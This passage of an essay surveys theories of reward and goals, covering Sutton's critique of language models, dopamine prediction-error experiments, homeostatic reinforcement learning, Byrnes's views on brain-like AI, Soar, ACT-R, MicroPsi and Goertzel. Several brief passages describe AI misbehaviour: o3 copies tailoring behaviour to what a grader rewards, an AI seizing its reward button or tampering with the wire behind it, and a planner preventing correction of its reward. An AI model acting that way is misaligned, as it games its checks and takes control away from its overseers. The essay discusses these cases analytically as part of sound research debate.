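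So Sutton's criticism applies to a model that has only been pretrained, and much less to most of the models people use. R1-Zero learned from a checker, and it also checks its own reasoning, which is a fallible form of evaluation. Copies of o3 changed their behaviour according to what they believed their grader would reward, which looks a lot like having a goal. His criticism remains strong where no reliable checker exists, such as in judging whether a new theory in history is good.

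In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about Oak Lab, Sutton also says that all learning is continual and that only the AI industry treats it as a separate phase. Adding a checker doesn't answer this complaint. According to the podcast's summary, he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and Oak Lab's agents are based on the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need constant updating. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so solving a hard problem for one user doesn't make it better at that problem for the next. The usual obstacle to changing this is that networks lose old knowledge as they acquire new knowledge, which Sutton considers "totally curable".

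## Whether the brain is a reward-maximising system

Animals learn all the time, as Sutton wants machines to. Neuroscientists have good evidence that animals learn partly through something like reinforcement learning. Most of that evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical released by certain cells deep in the brain. It is much stronger evidence that reward trains some parts of the brain than that the whole brain maximises reward.

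### Juice and surprise

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn from a quantity called the reward prediction error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the return the agent expected, and V(next) is the return it expects from its new situation. A positive error means that things went better than expected. The algorithm then raises V(now) by a fraction of the error, or lowers it if the error is negative.

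Suppose a thirsty monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1, with no discounting. If the juice is a surprise, the monkey expected nothing before it and expects nothing after it, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. If a light has come on before every drop, the monkey already expects 1 while the light is on, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The light itself is unexpected, so when it comes on, the expected return rises from 0 to 1 and the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = +1. If the light comes on but the juice never arrives, the error when the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

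In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys. The cells fired a burst when the monkeys received unexpected juice. After the monkeys had learned that a light predicted the juice, the cells fired at the light instead, and they briefly went quiet when the juice failed to come. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern matched the prediction-error formula that Sutton and others had developed in the previous decade.

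The match also suggests how reward could train a brain. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a burst of dopamine strengthens connections in the striatum, a region that helps to select actions, if they were active just before the burst. This makes the monkey more likely to repeat what it did before the unexpected reward. Subtracting the expected return serves the same purpose as the baseline in a policy-gradient algorithm.

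None of this makes the prediction error the monkey's goal. An animal that tried to maximise positive error would do best to keep its expectations low.

### Looking back from the reward

In the formula, learning runs forward from a cue to the reward that follows it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that mice instead work backward: when something good happens, the mouse searches its memory for what came before, and learns whether a tone preceded rewards more often than expected by chance. On this theory, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

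Suppose a mouse hears 10 tones, each followed by sugar water, and also gets 30 drops without a tone. The tone predicts sugar perfectly if we look forward from each tone, but if we look backward from each reward, a tone preceded only 10 of the 40. When Jeong and colleagues added drops without a tone, the dopamine response to the tone shrank, as the backward theory predicts.

This was one of eleven tests designed to separate the two theories. The experimenters measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where most researchers expected it to follow the prediction error. In the simplest test, mice that had never tasted sugar water got drops at random times, on average every 12 seconds. The error should be largest for the first few drops and then shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the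 first drop, so they didn't need time to discover that sugar was good. The response was also larger after a longer wait, although a drop that comes sooner than expected should be more surprising.

Other tests used a tone that came 3 seconds before the sugar. Dopamine responded to the tone long before the mice began to lick in anticipation, but under the standard theory the two should develop together. The experimenters then permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, although discounting should have reduced it. Dopamine also did not dip at 3 seconds, when the sugar used to arrive.

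These results count against particular versions of the reward prediction error more than against the idea itself, because the formula makes no predictions until a theorist decides what the mouse treats as a situation. If the mouse attaches a value only to the seconds between tone and sugar, the 30 unannounced drops should leave the tone's effect unchanged. But if it also attaches a value to the time between tones, the extra drops raise that value. A tone that lifts the expected return from 0.75 to 1 produces an error of only 0.25, so the standard theory can also explain the smaller response. The growing response to the first drops of sugar is harder for the theory to explain.

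A later experiment by Qian and colleagues used similar reasoning to defend forward prediction. They compared extra rewards that came unannounced with extra rewards that followed a different cue. The original cue preceded neither kind, so on a simple backward theory both should weaken its association with reward equally. The unannounced rewards weakened it more. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which defends the backward theory, replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as alike. If so, every announced reward still followed what the mice treated as the original cue, which would protect the association. This is possible, but it resembles the adjustment used to defend the prediction-error theory. Both sides can explain results that seem to contradict them by changing their assumptions about which events the mouse treats as the same, so both need independent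 evidence for those assumptions.

A finding about timing also supports the backward theory. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. By that rule, a mouse rewarded every ten minutes learns ten times as much per reward as one rewarded every minute, so both learn the same amount in an hour. An algorithm that learns a fixed fraction of the error on every trial doesn't predict this. Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, likewise found that behaviour depends on how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come, and that dopamine reflects this too.

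### Dopamine that ignores reward

Some dopamine signals seem to teach animals independently of reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to go left or right for water, depending on whether they heard mostly high or mostly low tones. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, dopamine behaved much like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, further back, dopamine on one side of the brain rose when the mice moved towards the other side, and it hardly responded to the water.

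The experimenters argue that the tail of the striatum receives an action prediction error, which is the difference between what the mouse does and how strongly that action was expected. If a mouse goes left after half of the low sounds, each left turn produces an error of 0.5. Once it goes left after nine in ten, the error is 0.1. The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned. It grew again when white noise replaced one of the familiar sounds, because the mice were making a familiar movement in response to something new. It didn't change when the water reward was larger or smaller than expected.

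Artificially triggering dopamine release in the tail of the striatum just as a mouse made a choice gradually made it more likely to repeat that choice when it heard the same sound. The mice didn't seem to find the stimulation pleasant, since they showed no preference for a place where they received it.

A simulated mouse with only the action signal never learned the task, because it began by choosing at random and kept doing so. A mouse with only the reward signal did learn, and one with both learned faster. Real mice fitted the combined model. Silencing the tail had no significant effect early in training but disrupted the choices of expert mice. Reward seems to start the behaviour, and repetition then turns it into a habit that persists even if the reward is no longer worth having.

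Two details leave room for doubt about the tail. Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice whose recordings did respond to reward, because this suggested that the optical fibres had missed their target. Checking the fibres' positions by microscopy in six of the eight helps, but it is still a little risky to exclude animals based on the result in dispute. Other laboratories have also found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as a puff of air. Greenstreet's group saw this in their own mice and can't yet explain how the two signals work together.

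Rats also learn without reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats learned to predict one neutral cue from another before any reward was involved. Dopamine tracked their errors about these cues as well as their later errors about reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports that artificial bursts of dopamine made rats associate a cue with whatever followed it, without making the cue itself valuable. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier evidence of this kind.

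If these results hold up, dopamine helps to build the sort of map that Tolman's rats formed while exploring his maze without reward. The brain would still contain a system that learns from reward, but it would also learn by predicting other things, and "maximises reward" would poorly describe what several of its parts are learning to do.

### A sudden appetite for salt

An animal can also want something it has never found rewarding. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats to expect a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a certain metal lever appeared. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives and presented the lever again. The rats immediately jumped on it and gnawed it, although such strong salt had always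 tasted disgusting to them.

Earlier experiments had produced much the same effect with flavours. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted a bitter or sour liquid only when it was mixed with salt. When the rats were short of sodium, they sought out the liquid without salt, even if they had not yet tasted salt while sodium-deprived.

A model-free learner would have stayed away from the lever, because it would have stored a value of, say, −1 for it and received no new reward to change that value. A model-based learner would have predicted the salt, but it would also have stayed away if its reward function always gave salt −1.

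To act as the rats did, an agent needs a reward function that depends on the state of its body. A designer can supply one by including the agent's blood sodium level as an input. But the agent must also apply that function in advance, to salt it only predicts and in a bodily state it has never experienced. An agent that must receive a reward before the reward can influence it would fail this test, however good its reward function is.

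Dopamine also changes with the body's needs. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine cells normally fell below its resting level. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) found that rats released less dopamine for a food after eating their fill of it.

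Kent Berridge has long held that dopamine's main function is to make animals want things. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), he and Terry Robinson (not the Robinson of the salt experiment) denied that it produces pleasure or causes animals to learn what leads to reward. The salt experiment supports the idea that wanting can change without new learning about the reward, but it isn't evidence against dopamine's role in learning. The artificial bursts in mice and rats are good evidence for that role, so dopamine may well drive both wanting and learning.

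### Reward as the fall in a drive

Salt is welcome to one rat and disgusting to another, so a theory of reward has to explain where the difference comes from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the levels that a body tries to maintain, such as its water content or temperature. The drive D is a measure of how far the body is from those levels, and the reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

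$$r = D(\text{before}) - D(\text{after})$$

Suppose the ideal water level is 10, a drink adds 2, and the drive is the distance from 10. A thirsty animal at 6 drinks and reaches 8. Its distance from the ideal falls from 4 to 2, so the drink is worth +2. A sated animal at 10 reaches 12, so the same drink is worth −2. An animal at 9 reaches 11, which is equally far from 10, so the drink is worth 0.

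The full theory allows for several needs at once:

$$D = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

Each h is the present level of something the body regulates, and h* is its ideal level. The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises. With n = 4 and m = 2, a drink that cuts a water deficit from 4 to 2 is worth 12, while a drink that cuts it from 2 to 0 is worth only 4, so thirstier animals should work harder for the same amount of water. A strong need also reduces the reward for meeting weaker ones. A meal that removes a food deficit of 2 is worth 4 to an animal that is only hungry, but about 0.5 to one that also has a water deficit of 4.

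Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if later rewards count for less, maximising these rewards is the same as keeping the body as close as possible to its ideal state. In discrete steps, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it maximises its return by minimising the discounted sum of its later drives.

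Discounting is essential to the proof. Without it, an animal with a water deficit of 4 would receive a total reward of 4 whether it drank at once or two hours later, so it would have no reason to hurry. If each hour's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, drinking at once is worth 4 and waiting two hours is worth 3.24. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

The theory also covers needs that haven't arisen yet. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, their temperature dropped less and less. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they must have learned to start warming themselves in advance. A simulated animal rewarded by reductions in drive learned to do the same.

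This is a good answer to critics who say that animals regulate their bodies instead of maximising a number, because in this theory regulating and maximising produce the same behaviour. The theory is also testable, since a physiologist can measure an animal's water deficit before seeing what it does. But it covers food, drink and warmth much better than curiosity or friendship, which have no obvious ideal level. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to dopamine and salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* gives such drives to artificial agents. To explain why the depleted rats rushed to the lever before tasting anything, the theory also needs a way for the animal to predict how far salt would reduce its drive.

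### An innate reward and a learning brain

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has a theory that allows for bodily needs, predictive learning and more than one teaching signal. He divides the brain into a part that learns during life and a part that is largely innate. The learning part includes the cortex and the basal ganglia (which contain the striatum). It builds a model of the world, learns which situations and ideas are promising, and chooses among plans. The largely innate part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply the reward. They make pain bad, and they make food good when one is hungry. Byrnes thinks they also give people a drive to feel liked or admired.

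He admits that not everyone would call this reinforcement learning. In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says the brain qualifies if the term covers anything that follows Thorndike's law of effect, the principle that animals tend to repeat what has worked, but not if it covers only the algorithms AI researchers currently use. Loosemore and his critics had disagreed about the term in much the same way.

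Byrnes doesn't think reward should train all of the brain's learning part. He imagines a camper who wakes to see a huge spider running at him. If this bad experience adjusted every connection in his brain to make such experiences rarer, he might learn to shake out his sleeping bag, but he might also learn not to recognise spiders. The parts of the brain that interpret the world therefore have to learn from whether their predictions come true.

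Even the parts of the brain that do learn from reward may need different rewards, as a young songbird shows. The bird has an innate sense of how good its song is. A better song should bring more reward, so that the bird learns which vocal movements produce one. But the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. If the same reward guided both, the bird would have the least reason to practise when it sang worst. Reversing the reward would make bad singers practise, but it would also train them to sing badly. Byrnes proposes sending different signals to the part of the brain that learns to sing and the part that decides whether to practise, and he says evolution produced the same solution.

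One commenter objected that a single reward could be enough for a bird with plenty of time and a large brain, which might notice that its song was improving and work out that more practice would bring more reward later. This is correct in principle, so the songbird example doesn't prove that a single reward function can't specify both singing and practice. It does show that a single training signal can be a very slow way to teach them, which matters because a real bird has only one juvenile period in which to learn.

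Byrnes complains that *Reward is enough* does not clearly separate evolution from learning during life. The claim that reward was enough to produce human intelligence is trivially true if natural selection counts as maximising reward, but he thinks it is mostly false if it is about what one brain learns from one reward during its life. His criticism is a little harsh, since Silver and colleagues did discuss evolution, but they gained a good deal from being able to use either meaning.

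### Wanting the button

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be a reinforcement learner, but he doesn't expect its reward function to be its goal. In his view, such an agent comes to want the things that have usually come just before reward. For example, someone who thinks of going to the sweet shop also thinks of eating sweets. That thought has often preceded reward, so the plan seems good. Byrnes doubts that brains calculate discounted sums of future rewards. If he is right, Keramati and Gutkin's proof describes what well-adapted behaviour achieves rather than a calculation that animals perform.

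Many people avoid highly addictive drugs even though taking them would be very rewarding. In Byrnes's terms, the reward function would give a high reward, but only after the person had taken the drug. The value function evaluates the plan beforehand and rates it poorly, so the person doesn't carry it out. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding, thereby changing their own reward function to match their values.

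He applies the same reasoning to an AI that gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. It will probably want the button pressed, and may try to seize it. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it, even if it knows exactly how the wire works. But if it tried this once, the huge reward would change its values, and it would want to do it again.

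One reader thought this was too delicate, because a slightly more intelligent agent might follow the wire from the button to its own reward circuit and start to care about the circuit. Byrnes answered that understanding a drug isn't enough to get anyone hooked on it. His answer shows that tampering isn't inevitable, but whether a given agent would avoid it depends on what its value function has learned. He concedes elsewhere that people differ, since some are hedonists. Turner restricted his similar prediction to model-free training, while Byrnes extends it to agents that plan, provided they judge their plans by learned values.

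A reward function can strongly shape a system's behaviour even if it isn't the system's goal. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that reversing AlphaZero's reward would produce an expert at losing. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably give only a few paragraphs to what the reward should be, and that neuroscientists similarly neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants a field devoted to designing reward functions. One difficulty is that a reward function can respond only to the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Because the human reward function sometimes produces compassion and respect for norms, he has spent years trying to work out how.

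This is also the basis of his reply to Silver and Sutton, who suggest building rewards from measurable signals, such as a user's heart rate and hours of sleep, and adjusting the mixture according to the user's feedback. Byrnes thinks that every such mixture would be dangerous in a sufficiently capable agent. An AI rewarded for its user's fitness might force the user to exercise, and a system that chooses among a hundred dangerous rewards would still choose a dangerous one. Correcting the reward later may not work either, because a good enough planner will foresee the correction and prevent it. Byrnes gives examples but doesn't prove that every mixture would be dangerous, and Silver and Sutton haven't shown that any would be safe. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but says that neither he nor anyone else knows what it is.

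### The puzzle of what reward is

People also pursue things for which evolution can hardly have supplied a reward, such as a proof of the Goldbach conjecture in number theory. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes why this is puzzling. Reward has to be simple enough to be innate if it is to train a brain from birth. It is hard to see how something that simple could also be rich enough to be what a person ultimately aims at, which includes truth, fairness and the happiness of one's children.

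One response is that reward is the innate signal triggered by things like food, sex and injury. On this view, science and love are only ways of getting more of the signal, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. Most people reject that life, and someone who can't stop scrolling through bad news regards the habit as a problem. Byrnes avoids this objection because he keeps the innate signal in his account but denies that people aim at it.

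De Font-Reaulx attributes the opposite response to Juechems and Summerfield (2019) and to Molinaro and Collins (2023), for whom reward consists in achieving goals that a person has acquired. This fits everyday experience well. Someone who golfs and then bowls on the same afternoon can be pleased by a low score in the first game and a high score in the second, although neither number has any innate appeal.

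Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, also derive the agent's description of the world from its goal. Standard reinforcement learning begins with a set of situations, called states, and attaches rewards to them. In their theory, a goal is a preference among probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. The agent treats any distributions it is indifferent between as the same state. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route as equivalent. If she also wants a coffee on the way, she needs to distinguish the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't.

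This would matter for the dispute about dopamine, which depends largely on what events a mouse treats as the same. If the mouse's goals determine that, an experimenter can't identify those events just by describing the tones and the sugar. However, Amir and colleagues take the goal as given, so their theory doesn't explain how anyone acquires a new one.

De Font-Reaulx's main objection to starting from goals is that if people learn their ultimate goals, something else must guide that learning, yet ultimate goals were supposed to guide it. He adds that a wish to prove a theorem and a craving for calories work too differently in the mind to be the same kind of thing.

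His own solution distinguishes the reward signal from what the mind pursues. On his account, the mind estimates a quantity he calls basic value and uses reward signals as evidence about it, much as it uses the image on the retina as evidence about how far away an object is. People judging distance aren't trying to obtain a particular retinal image. A drug that produces a strong reward signal is like an optical illusion, which a person can discount once she knows how it works. She can also revise her estimates by reasoning, as when she reads that a doughnut has 600 calories and wants it less. The salt-depleted rats fit this account fairly well, since they changed their valuation of the lever before they received any new reward.

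De Font-Reaulx and Byrnes agree that the reward signal isn't the goal, but they disagree about how to explain a person's refusal of an addictive drug. Byrnes thinks she is acting on values that the drug would change, and that those values needn't be estimates of anything. De Font-Reaulx thinks she is refusing misleading evidence about basic value, but evidence can only be misleading if there is a fact it misrepresents. He defines basic value by its role in controlling motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it correct. Until that question is answered, it is unclear how an illusion of value differs from a real change of taste.

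He concludes that a rational AI agent of this kind would not tamper with its reward, since it would only be deceiving itself. He also shows that an ordinary algorithm based on the prediction error can learn basic value if the signal is right on average. If the signal is consistently wrong, as when an agent that should value healthy food is rewarded for sugar, the agent can learn the wrong values without any tampering.

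## How cognitive architectures represent and choose goals

People who build cognitive architectures can write a goal directly into a system's memory, so they can avoid the question of how an innate signal gives rise to human goals. They still have to decide what form goals take, where new ones come from and what happens when two conflict. Most also use reward, though usually in a more limited role than Silver and colleagues give it.

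### One decision in Soar

Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Soar has no predefined structure for goals. A goal is any structure in working memory that the agent's rules treat as one. It may come from an instruction, from long-term memory or from the agent's own reasoning. However, Soar has a fixed procedure for choosing an operator, which is an action such as moving forward or retrieving a fact.

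Suppose the delivery robot runs on Soar, and its working memory contains an undelivered parcel for room 12 and a battery at 15 per cent. All the matching rules fire in parallel. One proposes continuing to room 12, another recharging, and a third a short cut down the stairs. Each proposed action, or operator, comes with an "acceptable" preference, which means only that it is available. Evaluation rules then add preferences that can rank one operator above another, mark it as the best or worst, or reject it. Here a rule rejects the stairs because the robot has wheels, but no rule compares continuing with recharging.

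The result is a tie, which is one kind of impasse, so Soar creates a substate. There, the robot can read everything in its original state and simulate the effects of operators. It calculates that the delivery will use 6 points of charge and the trip from room 12 to the charger another 5, which leaves 4. Recharging before the delivery would make the parcel late, so the robot adds a preference for continuing. This breaks the tie, Soar deletes the substate, and other rules send the command to the motors.

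The substate worked as a subgoal to choose between two operators, and nobody had given the robot that subgoal. Soar agents also get subgoals when no rule proposes an operator, or when they select an operator such as "clean the room" that no rule can carry out in one step. A Soar agent therefore gets a subgoal when it doesn't know enough to proceed, whereas an agent in Sutton's OaK would set itself a problem because some feature of the world seemed worth controlling.

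Soar then learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It traces the new preference back to the facts in the original state that the reasoning used, and turns those facts into the conditions of a new rule. If the robot compared its charge with the distance, the rule might be to prefer continuing if the battery can cover the delivery and the trip to the charger, and recharging would make the parcel late. Next time, the rule fires at once and there is no impasse. The robot learns this rule without any reward. If its reasoning was wrong, for example because it underestimated how much charge a delivery takes, the rule will lead it to repeat the mistake.

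Soar uses reward through rules that give an operator a number, which is an estimate of the future reward the operator will bring. It adjusts these numbers after each action by standard reinforcement learning methods. But it uses them only if the other preferences leave more than one candidate, and then it chooses at random, favouring operators with higher numbers. So the robot would never learn to take the stairs, however much reward lay at the bottom. Laird argues that this makes learning faster and dangerous behaviour less likely. It also means reward can't teach the robot that a rule has become obsolete, for instance after someone replaces the stairs with a ramp.

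This resembles the strict priority that Skalse and Abate showed a single Markov reward cannot express. Soar also reverses the usual relation between reward and goals, because an agent can derive its reward from a goal it already has. Soar has no built-in reward, so the agent's rules have to create one, typically by checking whether a goal has been achieved.

### Utilities in ACT-R

ACT-R keeps its current goal in a dedicated part of working memory called the goal buffer. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review, lists separate buffers for retrieved facts, perception and movement. The researcher who builds a model usually supplies the initial goal, and rules can replace it later. If several rules match the buffers' contents, ACT-R adds random noise to each rule's utility and fires the rule with the highest total.

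Reward changes the utilities. After a reward R, a rule with utility U moves part of the way towards it:

$$U_{\text{new}} = U + \alpha\,(R - U)$$

If a rule has a utility of 2, the reward is 7 and the learning rate α is 0.2, the rule's new utility is 2 + 0.2 × (7 − 2) = 3. The expression in brackets is a simple prediction error. Another reward of 7 would raise the utility to 3.8. Laird notes in his comparison with Soar that ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the last reward. It also reduces each rule's reward by the number of seconds since the rule fired, so a rule that fired three seconds before the reward gets 4 instead of 7, and its utility rises only from 2 to 2.4.

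ACT-R always uses utilities to choose among matching rules, so reward has more influence there than in Soar. Reward can also affect which goal the robot has, because a rule that replaces "deliver" with "recharge" in the goal buffer competes with the rules for continuing the delivery, and rewards will raise or lower its utility.

Earlier versions of ACT-R instead included the value of the goal in each rule's utility. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) describes how they counted each rule's successes and failures and recorded its costs. The utility was PG − C, where P is the probability of success, G is the value of the goal and C is the cost. Suppose a slow route succeeds 90 per cent of the time at a cost of 8, and a quick route succeeds 60 per cent of the time at a cost of 3. If the delivery is worth 20, the slow route has a utility of 10 and the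 quick one 9. If the delivery is worth only 10, the utilities are 1 and 3, so the robot switches to the quick route at once.

Under the newer formula, the robot would have to experience the smaller rewards before it switched. When ACT-R's designers moved it closer to reinforcement learning, they gave up some of the flexibility of representing a goal's value separately.

### Needs that compete

Neither architecture explains why an agent would want anything without instructions. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) makes the same criticism of the belief-desire-intention model, a well-known design in which an agent commits to some of its desires. The model doesn't explain where desires come from or how they change in strength.

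Their own proposal belongs to a tradition that starts from needs. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner founded it with his Psi theory, which he tested on simulated creatures that had to find energy and water on an island. Joscha Bach developed the theory into an architecture called MicroPsi, and Ben Goertzel and others adapted it as OpenPsi. In all three, each need has a target level, and an urge grows as the current level falls further below the target. Some needs are bodily, while others are social or intellectual, such as the needs for company, competence and certainty.

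A goal in this tradition is a situation that would satisfy an urge. Roughly, the agent scores each goal by multiplying the strength of the urge by the chance of satisfying it, then adds a bonus to the goal it is already pursuing. Suppose the delivery robot is making a delivery. Its urge for energy is 0.6 and it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the charger, so recharging scores 0.54. Its urge to deliver is 0.5 and success is certain, so delivering scores 0.50, plus a bonus of 0.10, and the robot carries on. When the urge for energy reaches 0.7, recharging scores 0.63 and the robot turns back. Recharging now gets the bonus, so a small change in either urge won't make the robot turn round again.

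Urges also change how the agent thinks. MicroPsi computes a small set of variables, called modulators, from the state of the agent's needs. Arousal rises with the total strength of the urges and makes the agent quicker to act. The resolution level sets how much detail the agent considers, and is highest when urges are strong but there is no hurry. Focus determines how firmly it sticks to its current goal. With an almost empty battery, the robot would consider fewer routes and ignore distractions. A reward function doesn't specify any of this. An agent trained by reward might still learn to think less in emergencies if doing so earned more reward, so modulators are best seen as a way for designers to spare the agent some of that learning.

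Mikeda and Goertzel replace bodily needs with needs suited to conversation, including competence, reducing uncertainty, staying within legitimate bounds and nurturing the user. They want the agent to keep each need within an acceptable range, not to "maximize nurturing forever" like a pathological caretaker.

In the main example, a distressed student opens a session with an agent that acts as a meditation guide. The agent's needs for nurturing, closeness and competence rise sharply, and its modulators shift towards warmth and attention to the student. It considers several abstract actions, such as empathising, guiding a breathing exercise and staying silent. A fast process favours the most pressing need, a slow one weighs all the goals, and the agent blends their preferences. If the fast process gives "empathise" 0.7 and "empathise, then guide breathing" 0.3, while the slow one gives them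 0.2 and 0.8, a 30 per cent weight on the fast process yields 0.35 and 0.65, so the agent chooses the longer action. In a crisis, the weight might be 80 per cent, and the agent would choose "empathise" by 0.60 to 0.40.

The slow process scores each action a by the following formula:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \Big(\prod_j C_{ij}\Big)^{1/p_i} \prod_k (1 - D_{ik})$$

For each goal i, w is the goal's weight, the Cs are the p considerations in favour of the action and the Ds are objections to it. Using the geometric mean of the considerations makes a low value count for more than it would in an ordinary average. Considerations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, whereas two of 0.5 give 0.5, even though both pairs have an ordinary average of 0.5. An objection of 1 reduces the goal's contribution to zero.

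Mikeda and Goertzel say that the formula gives strong objections the force of a veto, but it guarantees this only within a single goal. Suppose nurturing and legitimacy both have a weight of 1. An action that scores 0.9 for nurturing and meets a total objection on legitimacy gets 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. A harmless action that scores 0.4 on both gets 0.8 and loses. To work as a veto, the objection would have to count against the action's score on every goal.

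The agent still chooses by comparing totals. Mikeda and Goertzel write that it may stay silent because silence "maximizes overall need regulation". As in homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent can maximise how close its needs stay to their targets. After acting, the agent compares the change in its needs with the change it expected, and adjusts how strongly it favours that action in similar situations. This is close to learning from a reward prediction error, although the design has no variable called reward.

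### Goertzel's case against reward maximisation

Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", leads the development of a system called Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a mostly new design for an older framework, OpenCog. Hyperon combines several methods of reasoning and learning that share one store of knowledge. Goertzel has long opposed the idea that such a system should maximise a reward.

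He states the problem most recently in his paper with Mikeda, where they grant that reinforcement learning "gestures toward the problem of motivation" but deny that it solves it. They argue that a general intelligence has to balance several drives and remain coherent and stable as it changes over time. They put two "overgoals" above its ordinary goals. Individuation favours staying the same and keeping within safe limits, while transcendence favours exploring and growing. An agent with only individuation would become rigid, and one with only transcendence would become reckless.

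Goertzel draws the same contrast in a talk abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, between superintelligent reinforcement learners obsessed with particular goal functions and open-ended systems that keep balancing the two drives. He considers open-ended systems more desirable and more realistic.

In October 2025, Goertzel applied the argument to AI risk in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He accuses them of treating intelligence as pure mathematical optimisation and ignoring the experience, embodiment and social life that shape actual minds. He thinks a machine that could understand the universe deeply would be unlikely to pursue a single narrow goal. He accepts that a machine could do both in theory, but says that certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. His example is that mammals tend to be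 both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles.

Ben Goertzel argues against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He called the thesis "dishonest" in a debate that the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*. But he grants that such combinations are possible, which is what the thesis claims, so his disagreement is about which minds people are likely to build.

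The evidence for that claim is thin. Mammals feed and raise their young, which could explain their warmth without any general link between intelligence and kindness. Octopuses are clever, but they live mostly alone and sometimes eat each other. Goertzel is also encouraged that training can influence the values of language models. But if developers can change a model's values without much affecting its abilities, this suggests the two can vary independently.

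According to TubeGraph, a site that summarises podcasts, he also argues that human beings are hopeless at optimising arbitrary reward functions, so they might score low on Legg and Hutter's measure despite being the best example of general intelligence available. Defenders can reply that the measure gives more weight to simple environments, or that people really are less general than they think. But the argument raises doubts about whether the measure captures what people usually mean by intelligence.

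His best point is that a mind's goals can change as it develops. A standard reward function is set from outside and stays fixed. *Subjective functions* (2025) agrees that the ability to invent new objectives may be an important part of human-like intelligence. It proposes that an agent should choose its goals using a higher-order function, which ranks possible objectives instead of actions. This makes the agent's goals flexible, but someone still has to choose the higher-order function, and that choice raises the same question of what the agent ultimately pursues.

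Mikeda and Goertzel want a guarantee that any difference between two motivational states shrinks with each update, apart from a small tolerance. If each update halved the difference, a gap of 8 would fall to 4, then 2. This would prevent a small disturbance from growing into a breakdown. But it would also make two agents with very different priorities end up nearly alike if they had the same experiences, which fits badly with open-ended individual growth. Mikeda and Goertzel have not yet shown that their scoring formula satisfies the condition.

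According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), whether a general intelligence must generate its own goals is among the most contested questions in the field. One reason is that such goals would create a different kind of safety problem from goals a designer specifies. Goertzel says Hyperon's architecture makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee it. Nobody has yet built a Hyperon system capable enough to test this claim.

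### Goals by inference

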